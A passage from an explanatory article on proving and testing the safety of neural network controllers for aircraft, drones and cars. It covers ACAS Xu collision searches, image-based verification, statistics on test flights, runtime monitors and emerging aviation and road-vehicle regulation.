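Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to produce such a proof for the networks' whole operating range. They assumed, in the networks' favour, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The real system would have to handle pilot delay, sensor noise and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

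Their method first rounds the positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run a network on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons. Bak and Tran then work backwards from collisions:

1. They divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups. With positions rounded to 152 m, speeds to 30 m/s and headings to 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 groups.
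2. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. They run the networks on those earlier situations and discard any in which the advice would not have led to the collision.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no situations remain, which means that the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart. That is beyond the networks' range, so a complete encounter then leads from a valid start to a collision.

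### Collisions found in under a minute

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters using the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close.

In one encounter, a fast intruder came into range and the networks immediately advised the slow aircraft to turn, but it could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve this. In a more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks' advice turned it back and caused a collision.

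A third case points to a possible cause. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle from −180° to 180°, so a slight sideways movement by an intruder directly behind the aircraft can make this input jump from one end of the range to the other. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just as the angle jumped. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump, but the networks would need retraining.

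Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million encounters averaged 17 near mid-air collisions, or one in 88,000. When their vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches would have contained none. The simulated failures mostly involved slow aircraft and fast intruders. One sentence in the paper reverses the two speeds, but its figures are clear. In 150 million level encounters, the fastest aircraft to fail flew at 138 m/s, while the backward search found a failure at 269 m/s.

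These counterexamples prove that the networks can fail, but they don't show how often they would fail in real traffic, because the simulations chose speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range. Bak and Tran also did not run the same encounters through the original table, so some failures, such as the turn that came too late, may come from the table's design rather than its compression into networks.

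The method did prove that the rounded system is safe, under the ideal assumptions, when the aircraft flies at 305 to 366 m/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Those speeds, about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, are faster than an airliner cruises, so the result has little practical use for most unmanned aircraft. It also applies only if the aircraft uses the rounded inputs. Bak and Tran suggest using them because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, which makes it easier to check.

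### Repairs and other proofs

Several researchers have repaired the networks, but mostly by correcting individual outputs. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that 36 of the 45 networks violate at least one property and describes a correction that makes all 45 comply. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) repairs violations of property 2 in 34 networks. A network that satisfies these properties could still turn an aircraft back into an intruder's path over several seconds, so the repairs do not resolve the problems Bak and Tran found.

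Closed-loop proofs exist for simpler networks. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that networks inspired by ACAS X could be safe, whether they gave horizontal or vertical advice. Unsafe encounters became possible when they allowed the aircraft to move less predictably, but they showed how adjusting the scores could restore the guarantee. Bak and Tran point out that the horizontal version had half as many neurons per layer as the ACAS Xu networks and that its proof, which took 227 processor hours, used one fixed speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran's method checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute, but only with rounded inputs and ideal conditions. The earlier method can include sensor errors and pilot delay.

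*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removes the time limit. It uses a proof about the aircraft's motion to establish which advice is safe in each situation, then checks that the network gives only that advice. In vertical collision avoidance, the check took about 20 minutes for each of two previous advisories and found the networks safe in level flight. This approach is attractive because it connects a network's output to safety over the rest of the flight, but someone must first prove which outputs are safe.

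Another solution is to compress the table without introducing errors. Boniol and colleagues convert it into binary decision diagrams, which reach each advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions and store identical parts only once. One diagram represents nearly 90 million situations with 483,638 nodes. It gives exactly the same advice as the table, so a computer can search all the situations for a forbidden advisory. The diagrams leave out the scores, which Julian and colleagues use to choose the best advice when sensors leave the intruder's position uncertain. The diagrams would therefore need another way to handle that uncertainty.

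A hybrid can also use a "safety net" of table entries that overrides the network where it is unreliable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this as a way to certify neural networks. Boniol and colleagues object that the stored entries use up some of the memory that the network saves.

### All the images a runway camera might take

The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers, each with a known range, but the possible inputs to a camera-based controller can't be described so simply. TaxiNet, a network that helps keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway, uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A proportional rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

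A proof would have to cover every image the camera could take from each position, but no equation separates realistic images from the rest. Allowing every combination of pixels is far too broad, because even a 128-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, nearly all of which look like static. Allowing only small changes to existing photographs is too narrow, because a new shadow or wet patch can change many pixels by a large amount.

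*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and a few extra numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. The generator's output feeds directly into TaxiNet, so the two form one network. With two extra numbers, the combined network has four inputs instead of TaxiNet's 128, which is few enough for existing verification tools.

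Suppose the aircraft is 2.0 to 2.1 m right of the centreline. The tool might prove that, for every image the generator can produce there, TaxiNet's estimate lies between 1.7 and 2.4 m. From that range, the steering rule gives a range of steering angles, and from those the equations of motion give a range of positions at the next step. Repeating this for every starting position shows whether the aircraft could ever leave the runway. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the earlier work divided the starting positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells.

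The original team had to simplify the problem heavily to make this calculation possible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that they reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut the number of values per image from 216,000 to 128. They also replaced their first image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore covers images from the smaller network, which approximates a generator that itself only approximates the camera.

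The main weakness of this method is that the generator may not represent reality well. If two numbers control a scene's appearance, the generator can produce only a small family of images for each position. The proof holds only for images the generator can produce, so if a generator trained on dry runways is unable to produce wet ones, as may happen, the proof doesn't cover wet runways. *Stochastic World Models* compares TaxiNet's estimates on generated images with its estimates on real images kept out of the generator's training. This is a sensible check, but it still tests only a finite sample.

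The same 2026 paper treats an emergency braking system as an unsolved benchmark. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a car's front camera, and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the brakes 20 times a second. Even this task is simpler than steering through traffic.

### What a liquid controller adds

A liquid network would make a closed-loop proof harder, partly because its neurons usually respond along smooth curves, so splitting them into "on" and "off" cases no longer gives exact linear formulas. A verification tool would have to enclose each curve between simpler bounds, which adds error at every step.

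Memory is a larger problem, because a liquid network's command depends on the state of its neurons as well as its current inputs. A proof therefore has to track these states along with the vehicle's position. An ACAS Xu network's advice depends only on its current inputs, which include the previous advisory. A person can plot every neuron in a 19-neuron liquid network, but with Bak and Tran's method, rounding each neuron's state to ten levels would give 10¹⁹ combinations before counting positions or pixels, which is far too many to check exhaustively.

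For networks defined by differential equations, reachability tools calculate a tube that should contain every path the system can take from a set of starting states. Many of these tools enclose the possible states in a simple shape at every step, and the errors build up. For example, suppose a square set of states rotates by 45° at each step. After one step, the smallest upright square that contains it is 1.41 times as wide. If the tool then rotates and encloses each new square in the same way, the enclosure is 16 times as wide as the original after eight steps, although the true set has not grown.

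GoTube, a tool that several of the researchers behind liquid networks introduced in 2021, was designed to avoid this. It follows sample paths from the original set of starting states and sets the tube's width from limits on how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. Because it calculates each enclosure from the original set, the enclosures do not grow from one step to the next. The trade-off is that the tube contains all the paths only with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

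GoTube can analyse an LTC together with a vehicle if equations describe both. If the LTC takes camera images as input, those equations are not enough, because the next image depends on the view from the vehicle's next position. The analysis would also need a generative model of the images, and its guarantee would then have the same weakness as TaxiNet's.

None of the studies of the 19-neuron car network, the drones that flew to a red chair, or the later flights from a simulated room to a campus lawn includes a closed-loop proof that covers the camera. The proven bounds on an LTC neuron's state do not limit where the vehicle goes, so they cannot replace such a proof. The claim that such small networks are easier to verify is plausible for the 19 control neurons on their own, but a proof for the whole controller would also have to include the much larger convolutional front end and a model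 of every road image it might receive.

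## How much safety the tests can establish

No closed-loop proof covers the cameras of the liquid car and drone controllers, so the evidence for their safety comes from a small number of test runs. Each network in the 19-neuron study drove 11 laps. Chahine and colleagues flew each of their networks 40 times in each place, and the most reliable network in *MonoRace* made 43 flights.

### The range behind a success rate

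A network that reaches the chair on two thirds of attempts in the long run could easily succeed on 23 of 40 flights, or on 31. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, includes every rate for which the observed count lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count.

The liquid CfC reached the chair on the patio in 27 of 40 flights. At a true rate of 52%, one would expect 20.8 successes with a standard deviation of 3.16, so 27 would be 1.96 standard deviations too many. At a true rate of 80%, one would expect 32, and 27 would be about equally far below. The formula gives both limits directly:

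limits = [p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.675, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the formula gives (0.723 ± 0.153) / 1.096, or bounds of 52% and 80%. The table applies the same formula to other results. M23 is the most reliable racing network, and M17 is the one that won the time trial.

| Network and place | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, patio | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
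| NCP, patio | 21 of 40 | 52.5% | 37–67% |
| LSTM, patio | 11 of 40 | 27.5% | 16–43% |
| CfC, lawn | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| LSTM, lawn | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| NCP, lawn | 23 of 40 | 57.5% | 42–71% |
| M23, race track | 38 of 43 | 88.4% | 76–95% |
| M17, race track | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | 36–92% |

Combining the intervals for the CfC and the LSTM puts the CfC's lead on the patio between 18 and 57 percentage points, so this CfC was almost certainly better there than this LSTM. On the lawn, the NCP could be between 25 points worse than the LSTM and 16 points better.

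Two networks' intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison favors one of them. On the patio, the NCP and LSTM intervals overlap between 37% and 43%, but comparing them directly puts the NCP 4 to 43 percentage points ahead. The intervals overlap because each allows for chance error in its own count, but both counts are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions.

Huang and colleagues report 100% success over 20 indoor flights. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only long-run failure rates above about 14%, because a drone that fails on 14% of flights would still have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of completing 20 in a row. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing that a drone fails on fewer than 1% of flights takes 299 flights in a row without a failure, and showing that it fails on fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

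### One trained network or a whole design

Each of these intervals applies to a single set of trained weights, and retraining can change the result greatly. Quach and colleagues trained the same CfC design five times on the same data, and the average number of targets each network passed in a row ranged from 4.5 to 94.4.

Testing whether CfCs generally fly better than LSTMs requires several trained networks of each type. Chahine and colleagues appear to have flown one of each. More flights would measure those two networks more precisely, but the two might have differed even if they had shared a design. For a claim about the design, each training run counts as one observation, however many flights the resulting network makes.

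If the two designs were equally good, a single CfC would still beat a single LSTM half the time. With three trained networks of each design, all the CfCs would beat all the LSTMs by chance in 1 of 20 cases. With five of each, this would happen in 1 of 252.

The size of the problem depends on how much networks of the same design vary, which the chair flights cannot show. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Comparing one CfC with one LSTM, at 40 flights each, would then give a standard error of about 23 points for the gap between the designs. The observed gap of 40 points on the patio is 1.7 times that, which would be suggestive but not conclusive. If the team trained five networks per design and flew each one eight times, the total number of flights would be the same, but the standard error would drop to about 14 points and a 40-point gap would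 be strong evidence of a difference between the designs.

An operator who wants to fly one particular network can ignore this variation, because 40 flights with it are evidence about that network. The evidence applies only to those weights, so if the maker retrains the network to fix a fault, the new version needs its own tests or a separate argument that it is at least as reliable as the old one.

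### Flights like the ones in the test

The formula also assumes that each flight is an independent sample of the conditions in which the drone will operate. Flights on one afternoon share the same light and wind, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a team makes its 40 flights in four sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same session. They would then be worth only about as much as

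40 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 14

independent flights. With 27 successes, the interval would widen from 52–80% to about 42–86%.

Even that wider interval would apply only to this patio, with these chairs and a starting distance of about 10 m. The CfC was tested in only two unfamiliar urban places, the lawn and the patio, and its success rates there differ by more than 20 percentage points. More flights on the same patio would not show how it performs in other urban places.

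The distance test shows how misleading a valid interval can be when conditions change. In the training wood, the CfC reached the chair in 34 of 40 flights from about 10 m, which gives an interval of 71–93% for its success rate at that distance. From 30 m in the same wood, it succeeded in two of ten flights.

The racing figures come from one track and include mishaps that *MonoRace* attributes to development work or hardware. Engineers studying only the control network could reasonably exclude a crash with a clear hardware cause, but they would have to count it when assessing the safety of the whole drone, because a crash endangers people below whatever its cause.

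Simulation can add thousands of flights, but only under the conditions the simulator reproduces. A million simulated flights would measure the simulated crash rate very precisely but would not bring it any closer to the real crash rate, which the racing team's simulator predicted poorly.

### What aviation and road traffic demand

For large passenger aircraft, aviation authorities expect a failure that would be catastrophic to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less at the highest acceptable rate, so

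T = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once per billion flight hours on average would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to complete those hours. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

Even with conventional systems, engineers need more than test flights to meet this target. They also calculate how often components fail, duplicate critical parts and develop software through a strict process of written requirements and checks. The target is far too strict for most drones. A 1 kg drone over an empty field threatens very few people, and authorities accept higher failure rates for smaller aircraft.

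Still, the gap is large. M23 took about 23 seconds to fly two laps, so its 43 flights lasted roughly a quarter of an hour in total. Five failures in that time is about 18 per hour. The comparison is crude because the drone was flying fast through narrow gates with nobody on board. The chair flights are even harder to convert into a safety figure because most of their failures were probably harmless.

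For cars, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no more deadly than that, they would have to drive

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

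Measuring the rate of more common events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would show that the crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Test teams also count more frequent events, such as takeovers by the safety driver. PilotNet averaged about 500 km between takeovers on highways. Such counts are useful for comparing versions of a system, but they don't measure how many takeovers would have ended in a crash, or how many crashes would have been fatal.

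All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout, so a manufacturer that updates its network every few months can't simply add up the miles driven by all the versions.

### Staying within known conditions

Testing alone cannot close this gap, so engineers try to make safety depend less on the network. The simplest way is to restrict where and when the network operates. A delivery drone might fly only in daylight, in winds below 8 m/s and along surveyed routes. Aviation engineers call such limits the operational design domain. The limits reduce the variety of situations that tests must sample, so the same number of test flights is more informative.

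The limits only work if the vehicle or its operator can tell when the vehicle is about to cross them. A wind limit is easy to check with a good wind estimate. A limit such as "no strong glare" is much harder to check, because glare has no sharp boundary and may appear within a second as the drone turns.

Engineers can also leave out a condition they did not know mattered. For example, limits on mass, size and thrust would have allowed the real drones that bobbed up and down under RAPTOR's control, because those limits do not cover late velocity readings.

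### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can flag inputs that differ from the training data. One common design records the internal features a network produces for its training images, then raises an alarm when a new image's features are far from all of these. Another trains several networks and raises an alarm when their commands disagree.

False alarms are a practical problem when a detector checks 30 images a second. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, it would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. Even at one false alarm per million images, a drone would have one about every nine hours of flight. Engineers can raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but then the detector responds later or misses real problems.

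A more basic problem with novelty detection is that a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. The brick patio looked very different from the training wood, so a good detector would probably have stopped most of the CfC's 27 successful flights there. Familiar images from the training wood should not have triggered it, even though the temporal convolutional network failed in 37 of 40 flights there. Novelty detection is therefore more useful for a network that has already proved reliable in familiar conditions. It also misses faults that leave each input looking normal, such as a velocity reading that is plausible but 20 milliseconds old.

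### A monitor and a backup controller

Runtime assurance goes further by limiting what the network can do. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the network's proposed command many times a second. If the command could put the vehicle in a state from which a simpler backup controller couldn't save it, the monitor gives control to the backup. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the backup are safe, so the network can be any size or design.

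For a drone, the backup might simply brake and hover. At 4 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², it would stop within

4 × 0.1 + 4² / (2 × 4) = 2.4 m

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the nearest obstacle in the drone's path is more than 2.4 m away. If it switches at 2 m, the drone hits the obstacle even though the backup behaves exactly as its designers proved it would.

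A monitor with this braking rule is so cautious that it would repeatedly interrupt the network in the simulated timing tests by Huang and colleagues, where the drone flew at this speed among obstacles 98 cm apart on average. The team could instead use a backup that steers around obstacles, but that would be harder to prove safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to keep it flying.

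The monitor's greatest weakness is that it may rely on the same sensors as the network. While the racing drone's accelerometer was overloaded, a monitor using the drone's position estimate could have calculated that a gate was a safe distance away when it was much closer.

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to correct one error in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens once in a million hours. But if one in 50 of the network's errors comes from a sensor fault that also makes the monitor miss the error, those errors alone would cause an accident every 5,000 hours. Giving the monitor a second, different sensor would then prevent far more accidents than improving the network's success rate by a few percentage points.

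For an airliner using the same network as in this example, meeting the target of one catastrophe per billion hours would mean that the monitor and backup could miss only one error in ten million. No realistic number of test flights can show this directly, so the safety case would depend on proofs and independent sensors. A proof that covers only single commands is not enough, as Bak and Tran found when they followed the collision avoidance networks' advice over a whole encounter.

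### What aviation regulators accept so far

Aviation authorities have not yet settled how to judge learned components. According to the *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, traditional design assurance cannot be relied on for such systems. One reason is that measuring test coverage works poorly for neural networks. With ordinary software, engineers check that their tests exercise every part of the code, which exposes untested instructions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that nearly every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve full coverage and reveal almost nothing.

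The three authors work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write from the point of view of companies that want approvals. They say the European regulator, EASA, writes general guidance first, while the FAA starts from individual applications. Both regulators begin with functions whose failure would do little harm.

In aviation, components range from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. EASA initially excludes learned components at levels A and B, and accepts only offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. The car and chair-drone networks, which were trained by imitation, would meet the training requirement, but the racing network and RAPTOR's teachers would not, because they used reinforcement learning. A network with direct control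 of a passenger aircraft would normally fall under level A or B, so EASA would initially exclude it however it was trained.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a learned component's assigned level. A manufacturer that adds a monitor and a backup therefore can't assume that the regulator will treat the network itself more leniently.

EASA's guidance also asks applicants for measurable limits on how well a network generalises to new data. The FAA has described similar expectations, covering the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output and the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input. Forty flights on one patio would provide little evidence on the first two. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will start with learned systems.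 The liquid networks have fixed weights, so they would count as learned. Neural-Fly's 12 coefficients change throughout a flight, so its category is less clear.

### Standards that are still drafts

European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due six months later. The FAA has reservations because the draft focuses more on how a network is developed than on testing the finished network.

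EASA is also working on binding rules. It published a first rule proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new edition of its technical guidance, for comment, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The rule proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposal closed in March, EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

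The new guidance is more relevant to autonomous controllers because it extends EASA's work to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. It is still a proposal, and it doesn't by itself lift the restriction on levels A and B.

The small network closest to approval recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used the network to replace a slower algorithm. The function has level D, and Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that it meets the rules. The agreement gives Collins a way to seek approval, but it does not show that aircraft already carry the network.

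The first European approvals were also likely to involve systems that warn pilots. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September conference paper lists guidance, research and draft rules, but no certified system. None of these publications reports that a regulator has approved a small neural network to fly an aircraft.

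### The new rules for automated cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum of governments adopted two matching sets of international requirements for fully automated road vehicles. Neither covers systems that only assist a driver. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the requirements to take effect in January 2027. Countries that apply one set accept each other's approvals. The other set, which the United States, Canada and China backed, does not include this mutual recognition.

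Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". They must run an audited safety management system, record safety-relevant data and monitor their vehicles in service. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. These criteria address the weakness that the racing team found in its simulated crash rates.

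According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the version for countries without mutual recognition combines simulation, track tests and road tests with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Monitoring after the sale is a sensible response to RAND's calculation, because a large fleet in service covers far more miles than any test fleet. But passengers and other road users bear part of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

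The safety case must show that the system can perform the whole driving task. The 19-neuron network only steered, so it could not qualify by itself. A manufacturer using such a network as one component would have to make the safety case for the complete car. The new rules have not yet taken effect, and published accounts of them do not mention any approval of a small neural driving controller.
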